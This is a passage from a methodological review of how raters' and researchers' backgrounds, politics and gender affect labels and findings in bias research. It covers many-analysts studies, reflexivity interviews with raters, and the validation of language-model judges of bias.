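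Interviews with seven of the raters suggest that some of the disagreement came from their personal experiences. One interviewee said of the f-word that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response". One trans person regarded it as a word for gay men who aren't trans to reclaim, and so not theirs to use. The people who discussed the b-word had first encountered it mainly as an insult to women, and came across friendlier uses later, at college or online.

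The study had no panel of outsiders, so it doesn't show whether insiders disagree more or less than outsiders would. The raters received no training, and they saw the posts without the author's profile or the rest of the conversation, so some of the disagreement may reflect missing information rather than different values. The raters also came from networks for AI researchers, so they were more educated than most members of their communities. Still, the results suggest that belonging to a group isn't enough to make someone's label reliable.

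Researchers also have to decide who counts as affected. *WarBias* (2026), a Ukrainian test for stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by the war, had 34 raters. Ten reported that they or someone close to them belonged to one of these groups. This count doesn't separate members of the groups from people close to them, who may know a great deal about how others treat members but lack direct experience.

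How far researchers defer to people with lived experience should depend on the question. One well-informed local person may be enough to establish what a hand sign means, even if ten outsiders agree on a different answer. Community members' own reports are the best evidence of whether a word hurts them, but researchers need many such reports.

Deciding whether to delete a post is harder, since either choice may hurt members of the same community. Suppose 60% of them want it removed. A randomly chosen panel of three will vote to remove it only about 65% of the time, so a company that defers to such a panel is letting the decision depend partly on who happens to be recruited. A panel of several hundred would estimate the 60% quite accurately, but the company would still have to decide what it owes the other 40%, some of whom may use the word themselves.

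## Studies of researchers: do their gender and politics change their findings?

Researchers choose the items that raters judge, write the definitions that raters apply, and decide what the ratings mean. If background can affect a rater's labels, it may affect these decisions too. This is harder to test with researchers than with raters, because two research teams usually work on different data, so when their results differ, nobody can tell whether the researchers or the data caused it.

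### Many teams, one dataset

The many-analysts design removes this difficulty. The organisers give many teams the same data and question, and each team works independently. The teams are roughly like a panel of raters who all judge one item, the dataset. If their answers differ, the cause must be something the teams did, such as leaving out some cases, measuring a quantity in a particular way or making a mistake.

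Analysts testing the same claim on the same data disagree quite often. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test it again on the original data. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes varied more, with only about a third of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no closer to the original results than the others, though few rated themselves as beginners. Lack of skill therefore seems unlikely to explain the disagreement. To test whether politics explains it better, organisers have to ask analysts about their political views before showing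 them any data.

### The immigration experiment

In 2018 the social scientists Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke invited researchers to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care, housing and unemployment benefits. The 158 people who took part, most of them sociologists or political scientists, formed 71 teams of one to three. Each team received the same international survey data and immigration figures. The teams had to reproduce a well-known study that had found no effect, and could then extend the analysis as they thought best. Before starting, every researcher answered a question about whether their country's immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

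The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models (formulas fitted to data). Each one estimated how much support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but a tenth were falls of 7 percentage points or more, and another tenth were rises of 5 points or more. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences between the estimates.

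Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half the members strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws, nine as anti-immigration because at least one member favoured tougher laws, and the other 31 as moderate. After adjusting for team size, disciplines, statistical skill and experience of the topic, they found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 0.085 higher than those of anti-immigration teams (standard error 0.031). So if an anti-immigration team estimated that a one-point rise in the immigrant share cuts support by 5 percentage points, a typical pro-immigration team would estimate that it raises support by 3.5 points.

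That is a big gap, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the true figure could be much smaller. Most models from every kind of team also produced no significant result. In the unadjusted figures, the teams differed most clearly in their share of significant negative results, which made up 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates and 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

The labels should also be treated with caution. Only about a dozen of the 158 researchers favoured tougher laws, and one such member could be enough for a team of three to count as anti-immigration. Some participants may have hidden such views, since the organisers could see their answers. With 31 teams on one side and nine on the other, a simple comparison has a standard error of √(1/31 + 1/9) ≈ 0.38 of the standard deviation among teams, so a gap would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation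 to stand out clearly from chance.

Borjas and Breznau traced most of the gap to five decisions:

- whether to combine attitudes to jobs, health care and other programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by net migration per year
- whether to use a multilevel model for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
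- whether to include the 2016 survey

Combinations of decisions mattered more than any single decision, which had little effect alone. The teams used 58 combinations, and Borjas and Breznau averaged all the estimates from each one. The combinations that pro-immigration teams chose had averages 0.058 higher than those that anti-immigration teams chose, which is 68% of the full gap.

This percentage is probably too high. If only one team used a particular combination of the five decisions, the average for that combination is that team's result, so the calculation attributes all of it to the decisions. Borjas and Breznau also seem to have picked these five from the 103 recorded decisions because these five accounted for the differences.

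Other participants had scored descriptions of the teams' methods without knowing the teams' identities or results. Moderate teams received the best scores on average and pro-immigration teams the worst. Strong views may have led teams to make poorer choices. Reviewers may also have preferred conventional methods, which tended to reproduce the original finding of no effect.

### Why the original analysis found nothing

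Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke controlled for features of the teams' statistical models, so in effect they compared teams that had made similar choices. Borjas and Breznau object that politics would influence a result through these choices.

Comparing only teams that used the same measure can hide the effect of politics. Suppose that every team that measures immigration by the share of residents born abroad gets an estimate of 0.04, and every team that uses net migration gets −0.04. Eight of ten pro-immigration teams use the first measure, and eight of ten anti-immigration teams use the second. The pro-immigration teams' average is 0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.024, and the anti-immigration teams' average is −0.024. An analyst who compares only teams that used the same measure would find no gap and report that politics made no difference, although it had determined which measure most teams used.

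The objection is sound, because the original analysis can show only whether politics affects findings among teams that chose the same methods, not whether it affects findings at all.

Controlling for researchers' discipline can still be justified. A discipline may affect both its members' politics and their favourite methods, so a gap between political groups could be a gap between economists and sociologists, for example. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline for this reason. Before the adjustment, the average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. The large gap appears only when the analysis compares teams with similar disciplinary backgrounds.

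### Four teams that dropped out

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but disputed the adjustment. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect of politics was no longer statistically significant. The effect also disappeared when they used the same outcome measure and weighting as Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke.

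A team can be in a dataset and still have no influence on the result. The adjustment gives each disciplinary category its own baseline, and if a category contains only one team, the statistical model can set the baseline to match whatever that team found. For example, a large negative effect reported by a strongly pro-immigration team would normally count against the hypothesis, but it may not count at all if no other team is in the same category. The categories were narrow enough for this to happen. Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* (2026) describe one for teams of three made up mainly of sociologists but led by a political scientist.

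Borjas and Breznau ran 883 variations of their analysis and found an effect in 88% of them, using a 10% significance threshold rather than the usual, stricter 5%. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes Auspurg and Brüderl as saying they ran 84 variations and found a significant effect only in the published version and two similar ones. The two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and their results mostly reflect which variations each considered reasonable.

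In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and see no need to correct their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply (Breznau and Borjas, 2026), they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one, and they suggest that the critics may therefore be biased themselves. This argument is weak because people tend to check studies they already doubt, and even a biased critic can be right about whether four teams affected an estimate.

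A finding that depends on four teams out of 71 isn't secure, whether the coding was an error or a choice. But the blog post's title overstates the opposite case. With only nine anti-immigration teams, a real effect of moderate size could easily fail to reach significance. The dispute doesn't change the wide spread of estimates or weaken the objection to the original analysis, which is a matter of logic. The experiment has not settled whether the researchers' politics contributed to that spread.

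It provides even less evidence about gender. The organisers recorded whether team members were men or women, and Borjas and Breznau used this information when filling in a missing value, but their published analysis compares teams by politics.

### Men, women and evidence of gender bias

Researchers also judge other people's findings, as reviewers and readers. Experiments on these judgements can give stronger evidence about causes, because an experimenter can randomly vary a study's conclusion while keeping its methods the same. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment by Stephen Abramowitz and colleagues (1975), in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. In one version the activists had higher well-being than other students, and in the other they had lower. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had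 higher well-being.

*The Quality of Evidence Revealing Subtle Gender Biases in Science* (Handley, Brown and colleagues, 2015) tested whether men and women are equally receptive to evidence of gender bias. In one experiment 205 members of the public, and in another 205 university faculty, read the summary of a real study, which reported that science faculty had rated the same job application lower when it carried a woman's name. (Corinne Moss-Racusin, who led that study, also co-authored the 2015 paper.) Men rated the research less favourably than women did, and the gap was especially large among faculty in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

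The third experiment randomly gave 303 members of the public either another summary reporting gender bias or an altered version reporting none. Men judged the summary reporting bias less favourably than women did, and the reverse was true of the altered version, so one could describe either sex as resisting an unwelcome finding. But the evidence was weak, because the difference between the two patterns was barely significant and the gap between men and women on the version reporting bias was not significant by itself.

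In *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence*, Shanks, Coles and Yeo (2024) repeated the work with a larger sample. They recruited 1,171 members of the public for three experiments and analysed the answers of 1,161. Participants used a scale from 1 to 6 to answer the 2015 study's four questions about the same summary. They also rated a comparison summary that did not report gender bias, which could show whether men judge research in general more harshly.

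| Experiment | Participants | Men's average | Women's average | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 4.31 | 4.49 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 633 | 4.52 | 4.48 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 278 | 4.47 | 4.64 | 0.17 |
| All | 1,161 | 4.46 | 4.52 | 0.06 |

None of these gaps was statistically significant. The reported test implies a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.17 points for the combined gap, which is compatible with a small difference but not with one as large as Handley and colleagues found. Inattentive participants could have hidden a real difference. Among the 194 people who passed a comprehension test in the third experiment, the gap was 0.21 points, on the edge of significance. But Shanks and colleagues also used the time people took as a rough measure of attention in all three experiments, and found no sign that the gender gap was larger among attentive participants.

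Shanks and colleagues combined their results with the original three experiments and five by Xiao and colleagues. In 10 of the 11, men were less favourable than women, and the average gap was about 0.2 standard deviations, so Shanks and colleagues don't conclude that the difference is zero. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen woman would rate the research higher than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. The original gap was larger, at 0.37 standard deviations, perhaps because attitudes have changed since 2015 or because the first result was partly luck.

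In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, people's moral commitment to gender equality predicted their ratings, and gender no longer predicted them once the analysis controlled for this commitment. Similarly, *D3CODE* found that a moral attitude predicted ratings of offensive language when demographic traits alone did not. But Borjas and Breznau's objection applies here too. If women are more committed to gender equality partly because of their experiences as women, controlling for commitment removes one way gender could affect their ratings.

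The most relevant result on researchers is still the 2015 finding on science faculty, which comes from part of a sample of 205. Shanks and colleagues tested only the public, but they suspect that the faculty result was a false positive and cite another attempted replication that gives this some support. Their experiments also deal almost exclusively with one famous study of hiring, so it isn't clear how men and women would rate evidence that a language model gives women worse career advice.

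### Interviews with people who build the categories

In the immigration experiment, the organisers recorded the methods that teams submitted, but not the ones they tried and abandoned, or why they abandoned them. Borjas and Breznau therefore can't tell whether a team consciously searched for a result it liked or simply stopped looking when it found one. Interviewers can ask researchers about this and about where the categories in a dataset came from, whereas teams in a many-analysts study receive most of their data ready-made.

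Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024), in *Products of Positionality*, interviewed technology workers about computer vision, software that interprets pictures, and examined how the workers' identities influenced the categories it uses for people. Hypothetically, a developer who has never had trouble with a form that offers "male" and "female" may give a face-recognition dataset the same two labels without regarding this as a decision, while a trans colleague would be more likely to notice that it is one.

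The companion study *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* examines the workers clients hire to collect and label the pictures. Clients often expect them to work quickly and objectively, as if they were part of the machinery. Interviews and observation showed that the workers' own positions shaped how they labelled identity, in ways that can't be described only as correct or incorrect. A company that wants to change its labels would therefore need to consider both who writes the list of categories and who applies it.

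Interviews can also bring out objections that don't show in the finished product. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, activists and other technologists to ask what counts as legitimate work on AI ethics. Suppose the trans colleague did object to the two labels and the team decided that a personal complaint wasn't evidence. The dataset would look the same as if nobody had spoken, so an experiment comparing finished datasets would miss the disagreement.

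Interviews are a poor way to estimate how often something happens or how large its effect is. People who volunteer to discuss identity may think about it more than their colleagues do. They may also misremember why they made a choice, or come up with a respectable reason for it afterwards. And without a comparison, an interviewer can't know whether a customer, a deadline or an older dataset would have forced a developer with a different background to choose the same labels.

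### From immigration and hiring to tests of AI

Part of Borjas and Breznau's explanation fits AI research well. Politics can influence a result only if researchers have reasonable choices that change it, and tests for bias offer many. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the form of the items alone can greatly change a model's score. Researchers who write their own items and set their own cut-offs have more freedom than the immigration teams, who all started with the same surveys. Borjas and Breznau also warn that AI may make it much easier for motivated researchers to search for a design that confirms what they believe. This warning is quite relevant to bias tests, because researchers can change a prompt or a cut-off and rerun the test with little effort.

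The evidence that researchers' politics or gender affects these choices is weak even in studies of immigration and hiring, which is partly why it doesn't carry over to tests of AI systems. Another reason is that the incentives differ. The immigration teams had little to gain from a particular answer, while a company that tests its own model may have a lot to gain, and this commercial interest could easily matter more than the politics of its staff.

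In a direct test, the organisers would give many teams the same language model, budget and question, such as whether the model gives women worse career advice than men. They would record each researcher's gender and politics beforehand, and keep every version of the bias test that each team tried, including those it discarded. The study would need about 175 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the findings of two kinds of team.

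They would also have to recruit people with different political views. Nearly half the researchers in the immigration experiment strongly favoured relaxing the laws, and none chose the strictest answer. If almost everyone who volunteers to test AI for bias has similar politics, comparing their teams will not reveal the assumptions they share, as Harding's argument about repeated experiments implies.

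## Experiments that ask raters to reflect on their own background

Rating studies usually ask raters for their age, gender, race and similar details once, before labelling starts. Perhaps these details predict individual labels poorly because people don't draw on their whole background all the time. Someone who emigrated as a child may not think about it while labelling fifty tweets in a hurry. Two studies from 2026 asked raters to reflect on their own backgrounds, a practice called reflexivity that had mostly been used by researchers.

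### Thirty raters and two advertisements

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, adapted the Social Identity Map for 30 crowdworkers. Danielle Jacobson and Nida Mustafa had published the map in 2019 to help researchers understand how their social position might make their work easier or harder, as FORRT's *Positionality Map*, a glossary entry, explains. The adapted version took raters 32 minutes on average:

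1. Raters said what they understood by "social identity", then gave their ethnicity, gender and ability (whether they had a disability, for example).
2. They noted keywords for how each of these had helped or hurt them at work, in education or in relationships.
3. They rated the fairness of two texts. One advertised a secretarial job that required native English and especially encouraged women to apply. The other advertised luxury skincare.
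4. They went back through both texts, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each passage with the parts of their identity that had shaped this impression, and explained the link.

One Black woman's tags show that she thought of her gender when the job advertisement mentioned male-dominated management, and of her ethnicity when she read the skincare text, which she took to treat darker skin as inferior. A form would have recorded the same gender and ethnicity for both texts. A non-binary rater added "feminist", which wasn't on the list. One man had never encountered discrimination in hiring but could imagine being upset by an employer who wanted only women. Some raters named things they were badly placed to judge, such as the difficulties of disabled people. One woman first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that requiring native English would exclude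 people who had learned it perfectly well.

The tags were less reliable than the explanations. One rater objected that people on low incomes couldn't afford the skincare products, but tagged the passage with her gender. Raters also scored each text before explaining their score, so some explanations may give reasons they thought of only afterwards. The phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" pleased one woman and insulted another. The advertisement in the preprint's appendix doesn't contain this phrase, so some raters may have seen a different version.

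Five raters gave interviews about the experience. One man became emotional remembering his childhood efforts to fit in. A white woman felt guilty about admitting that her skin colour had given her advantages, and another woman was uncomfortable until she learned that Prolific, the recruitment platform, wouldn't share her answers. In the main study some raters wrote almost nothing, and one explanation was just the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret these short answers as a decision to hold back, though raters in a hurry would also write little. The researchers warn that a combination of personal details can identify someone who hasn't given a name.

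Every rater went through the same steps, so there was no comparison group to show whether reflection changed the ratings.

### An interview before the labelling

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) used a comparison group in *Activating the Annotator*. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, each of whom labelled ten short posts about immigration, religion or gender, for a total of 1,040 ratings of 30 posts. A language model interviewed 60 of the raters before they started labelling, and the other 44 had no interview. Half of each group met the study's criteria for lived experience of the topic, such as having migrated.

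The interview procedure, called AXLE, begins with a story about a local dispute. For immigration, the story is about a heated town hall meeting on housing for undocumented migrants. The model then asks how the story connects with the rater's own life, one question at a time, for up to five turns. Its instructions list seven subjects that it should explore without naming them to the rater, including class, language, disability and closeness to the people affected. If an answer is very short, the model asks for a concrete memory. Finally, a model turns the conversation into a first-person account of about 174 words, which the rater reviews and can reopen while labelling.

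All raters then scored each post from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), explained their score in at least 50 words, and rated how relevant their identity or experience felt. The comparison group read no story and described their connection to the topic only after labelling.

Interviewed raters gave an average harm rating of 3.12, against 2.78 for the other raters. They called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5% for the other group, and rated their own experience as more relevant (3.35 against 2.94). The researchers also analysed 240 explanations by 24 raters. About half of the interviewed raters' explanations relied on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with a fifth of the other group's. The interviewed raters relied only on the literal wording in 12.5% of their explanations, compared with 40.8% for the other group.

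The interview had larger effects on raters who hadn't been recruited for lived experience. Their harm ratings were 0.40 points higher with the interview, compared with 0.28 points higher for raters who had been. In the sample of explanations, the share that mentioned any of the seven subjects rose from 10.0% to 48.3% among raters not recruited for lived experience, and from 36.7% to 56.7% among those who were. For instance, some heterosexual men who labelled posts about gender wrote about class and the region where they grew up.

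However, the difference between 0.40 and 0.28 is weak evidence. The reported test of the overall effect implies a standard error of about 0.16 points. The standard error of the difference between two effects, each measured in half the raters, is roughly twice that, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.12. The explanations show a larger difference, but they come from only six people in each combination of interview and lived experience.

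### Entropy and agreement

Munir and colleagues also wanted to know whether the interview made raters' labels more varied. They used Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly answers spread across the available labels. If p is the share of raters who chose a label, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the labels that someone chose. Suppose eight raters judge a post, and four choose "not harmful", two "ambiguous" and two "clearly harmful". The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. It would be 0 if all eight agreed, and an even split across all five labels would give the maximum of about 2.32 bits. Entropy ignores how far apart the labels are, so an even split between "not harmful" and "likely not harmful" gives 1 bit, as does one between "not harmful" and "clearly harmful".

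Average entropy was 2.05 bits with the interview and 1.88 without it, equivalent to an even spread over about 4.1 labels instead of 3.7. Entropy was higher with the interview on 20 of the 30 items. By a standard approximation, differences in panel size explain only about 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit gap. Larger panels tend to have slightly higher entropy because rare labels have more chances to appear, and on immigration the interviewed panel had 36 raters while the other had 20.

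Overall, Krippendorff's alpha fell from .111 to .066, so agreement was close to chance in both groups. But on immigration, which had more than half the raters, alpha rose slightly, from .082 to .096. It fell from .103 to .001 on religion and from .130 to .031 on gender, with only 12 raters in each group.

Alpha can also fall without any increase in disagreement about a single item, because the disagreement expected by chance shrinks when different items get more similar ratings. Without the interview, items about religion averaged 2.53 for harm, and items that combined several themes averaged 2.91. With it, the averages were 3.33 and 3.27. This smaller gap may explain part of the fall in alpha in the religion group, because the spread of labels on the religious items hardly changed.

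### Did raters do what they thought the researchers wanted?

Demand characteristics are cues that reveal what a researcher hopes to find. A person who has just spent several minutes discussing hostility to migrants might guess that the researchers expect them to find harm in posts about migrants. Munir and colleagues accept that this could explain the higher harm ratings. Their main reply is that agreement should have risen if the interview had simply pushed raters towards an expected answer. Instead, the entropy result shows that the labels became more varied.

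This reply is not enough, because pressure that affects only some raters also increases variety. Suppose ten raters would all give a post a score of 3, but five of them raise it to 4 to please the researchers. The average rises to 3.5 and the entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, although nobody has used any lived experience. The interview also suggests to raters that they should judge from their own background, so those who want to please the researchers may well vary their scores in different ways.

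The results by topic weaken the reply further. Harm ratings rose most on religion, by 0.80 points, and there the raters moved together, as they would if they were all responding to the same push. Entropy rose most on gender, from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, but the average harm rating barely changed (2.94 without the interview and 2.88 with it). The greater variety of ratings on gender therefore can't rule out a demand effect on religion, though it is evidence against the interview having pushed everyone towards "harmful" on every topic. Each topic had few items, so these patterns are uncertain.

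Research suggests that demand effects are small. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), researchers told some of the 2,254 Prolific participants their study's hypothesis. These participants believed it, but their behaviour, moral judgements and attitudes to groups didn't detectably change. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues pushed participants in opposite directions in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (2024) and found a very limited response. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

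However, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Nicholas Coles and two colleagues, combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found that demand cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The expected range for a new case was wide, from 0.46 away from the hypothesis to 0.89 towards it. The gap in harm ratings between interviewed and other raters is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so an average demand effect would account for about half of it and a large one for all of it. An interview and a written account of one's own life could also influence people more than a sentence stating a hypothesis.

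The story may have influenced the ratings. In the one about religion, a prominent local figure attacks a bakery for celebrating a minority holiday, and neighbours queue to support it. Munir and colleagues intended their stories to be neutral, but this one describes hostility to a religious minority just before raters judge posts about religious minorities. Since the comparison group didn't read it, the experiment can't separate the effect of reading the story from the effect of recalling one's own experience. Munir and colleagues also don't mention random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

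The interviewing model could steer raters too. Of the 12 written accounts the researchers checked, five contained something the rater hadn't said or had put differently. In half of the 12 conversations, raters gave mostly short, general answers. Two raters ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence, which looks more like following a formula than reflecting on each post.

The researchers used the immigration data to settle the interview's rules, then included those 56 raters in the results. People who adjust a procedure while looking at its results may stop when the results look good, even if they don't mean to. This can't explain the fall in alpha, which came entirely from the other two topics, but it could have affected the average harm ratings.

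The researchers also wrote the items to divide readers by experience. One item, "Demographic change at this pace isn't natural. Someone is choosing this", contains no slur, and a reader might take it as a complaint about policy. Someone who knows the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations will probably read it differently. Munir and colleagues therefore call their effects an upper limit. An interview would have much less room to change how people rate an explicit threat.

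### A trait or a state

Munir and colleagues conclude that background behaves more like a state that a task can activate than a fixed trait. They point out that raters recruited for their lived experience found the posts more relevant to them, but their harm ratings didn't detectably differ, whereas the interview changed both perceived relevance and harm ratings. The other raters also had experience to draw on, often in areas the recruitment questions hadn't covered.

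That last finding also fits the trait view. The recruitment questions covered only one subject per topic and may have missed stable traits, such as class, that mattered more. They also misclassified some raters. Of the 12 recruited as having no lived experience of the religious topic, five said they had direct personal experience of it. Raters also have lasting habits, which would be hard to explain on a pure state view. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a person's other ratings help to predict the next one.

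The two views are compatible if a lasting trait affects judgement only when something brings it to mind. People keep their party loyalties for years, for example, but Roush and Sood (2026) found in *An Unclear Gap* that the wording of a question changes how much these loyalties affect people's answers. They showed Americans figures for small falls in unemployment and inflation, in questions that mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. People rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when the question mentioned the opposing party.

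The text being judged can also act as a cue. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses 44,813 hate speech ratings of comments about people of colour. It treats differences between raters of different races as differences in which cues they associate with hate speech, rather than as fixed properties of the raters or their racial groups. The Black woman who thought of her gender for one advertisement and her ethnicity for the other fits this account.

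To test whether background affects labels only when raters are reminded of it, researchers could interview the same people twice, in random order, once about their experience of migration and once about something unrelated, such as cooking. After each interview, they would label a similar set of posts about immigration. If background is a fixed trait, the labels should be much the same both times. If it needs a cue to affect labels, migrants' labels should change more than other people's after the interview about migration. If everyone's labels changed equally, the interview would probably be affecting them in some way other than by activating their experience of migration.

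If background is a fixed trait, a form completed once is the right tool, and researchers need better questions, perhaps about moral attitudes or class, because the current ones predict labels only weakly. If it is a state that depends on what the rater has in mind, the form records only the experiences a rater could draw on. Two panels with identical answers could then label the same items differently because one had read a story about migrants first. A study that found no difference between men and women might have failed to bring gender to mind. But a defender of the state view could say this about any null result, so, as with Harding's standpoints, researchers would have to decide in advance which cue should activate which experience.

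If a lasting trait affects judgements only when something cues it, researchers need both the form and a record of everything raters read or discussed before labelling. The form would still help to recruit the right panel, because an interview can remind people of a migration only if they have migrated. Researchers could also ask which part of a rater's background mattered for each item, as Arzberger and colleagues did, but the discomfort their raters described is a reason to ask this only for a few difficult items and to let people decline. The record of what raters saw beforehand also matters because, as Munir and colleagues point out, someone could use an interview like theirs to produce the labels they want.

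## Tests of language models as judges of bias

Recruiting and interviewing raters takes time and money, so many researchers have a language model do the labelling instead. It is still unclear whose judgement a label reflects, because models learn to judge from text and ratings that people produced. Researchers usually check a model's labels by comparing them with people's, and the result depends on which people they choose.

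### How researchers approve a judge

To set up a model judge, researchers choose a model, write instructions that define bias, and specify the form of the answer. They then compare a sample of its labels with human ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Redirected, Not Removed*, a study of nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and social class. They gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2 and two versions of Grok 4.1. In four of the seven tasks, the models chose between given options, so simple rules could score the answers. In the other three, the models wrote freely, and the team used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

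The judge decided whether a completed sentence contained a stereotype, and whether a model had given the person from the marginalised group the lower-status of two jobs. It also scored short essays for bias from 1 to 4. Its instructions were to go by "common societal perceptions" rather than personal judgement.

Two authors then labelled 150 replies, 50 from each of these tasks. Their kappa with the judge on whether a reply was stereotyped was 0.79 overall. Their kappa with each other was 0.87, and the team concluded that the judge was not a significant source of error. If half the replies were stereotyped, a kappa of 0.79 would mean that the judge and an author disagreed on about one reply in ten. With 150 replies, the 95% interval for that kappa is roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

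This check is circular because the team chose the groups, decided which associations count as stereotypes and wrote the judge's instructions. Agreement with two of its members therefore shows only that the judge follows the team's idea of a stereotype. If those two authors saw nothing wrong with a story about a poor but honest family that many working-class readers would find patronising, the judge would score higher by accepting the story than by flagging it.

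The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the seven models being tested, as in the study by Berrayana and colleagues. It had the lowest stereotype score of the seven on each of the three tasks it judged, but on none of the four tasks scored by rules. It may write less stereotyped text. But one of the main findings of Kumar and colleagues is that its score falls from 1.00 when it makes decisions to 0.57 when it completes sentences, and the first score came from fixed rules while the second came from the model itself. If the team divided the 150 replies evenly among the models, only about 21 came from GPT-5.4-mini, too few to reveal moderate leniency towards its own work. A second judge from another company would have been a better check.

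Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, compared their judge, GPT-5-mini, with 47 study participants and report that its scores correlated well with theirs. The judge reads several answers to versions of a question that differ in one detail. When a co-founder asked for an email proposing how to split a company's shares, for example, Grok 4 suggested 40% for a man and an equal 33% for a woman. The judge scores the strength of the bias (B), how relevant the difference is to the question (R) and how openly the answer acknowledges it (A), each from 1 to 5. It also records whether the bias comes from a refusal to answer (F, from 0 to 1). The team combines these into one number:

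score = B × (1 − R/5) × (1 − A/5) × (1 − F/2)

Strong bias that is irrelevant, unacknowledged and not due to a refusal scores 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. If the answer discusses its own bias fairly openly (A = 3), the score falls to 1.6, below the team's threshold of 1.8 for a high score. Participants' agreement with the judge about the strength of a bias doesn't show that they agree that admitting it should halve the score. GPT-5 scored as the least biased model in this study, ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, and the judge was a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5.

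### Harm ratings from 23 models and 247 people

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) left the judgement of harm to others. They had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one trait of the main character, such as being Jewish or living in the countryside. Three small models recorded the character's other traits, and the researchers used statistical tests to find pairs of traits that occurred together at least twice as often as expected. If 10% of all characters worked in finance, for example, at least 20% of Jewish characters would have to do so for the pair to count. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts.

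This produced 1,580 different associations. The team recruited 247 people in the UK to judge 50 associations each, so about eight people rated each one. They rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and separately said whether the pattern was common in reality. Each of the 23 models then answered the same questions three times. Every model had produced associations with a median human rating of 4 or more, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash.

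The correlation between the average human and average model ratings was 0.62, where 1 would mean that people and models ranked the associations in the same order. Single models ranged from 0.45 (Grok 4) to 0.57 (GPT-4.1). The 0.62 understates how close the models were to the panel, because chance in the human ratings limits how high these correlations could go. Individual ratings of an association had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so an average of eight ratings has a standard error of about 0.35. The averages had a standard deviation of only 0.59, so chance accounts for about 0.35²/0.59² ≈ 35% of their variation. Even a model that matched British opinion exactly would therefore reach a correlation of only about √0.65 ≈ 0.8.

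The remaining disagreement depended on the topic. Models rated associations involving gender 0.12 points more harmful than people did, and those involving whether someone is transgender 0.15 points more. They rated associations involving age, religion, immigration, education, income, marital status, politics, employment, and city or country life 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, and topics rated about 0.13 points less harmful hardly stand out, because models' ratings were 0.11 points lower than people's overall. But the pattern was much the same across companies after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for some models being harsher in general.

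Research on fairness has historically concentrated on gender, which may have made models more sensitive to it. Education, employment and income were also among the traits most often involved in the harmful associations that models produced. A developer who has a model check its own stories would therefore rely on it most for traits where its harm ratings fall short of people's.

### A British panel for ten languages

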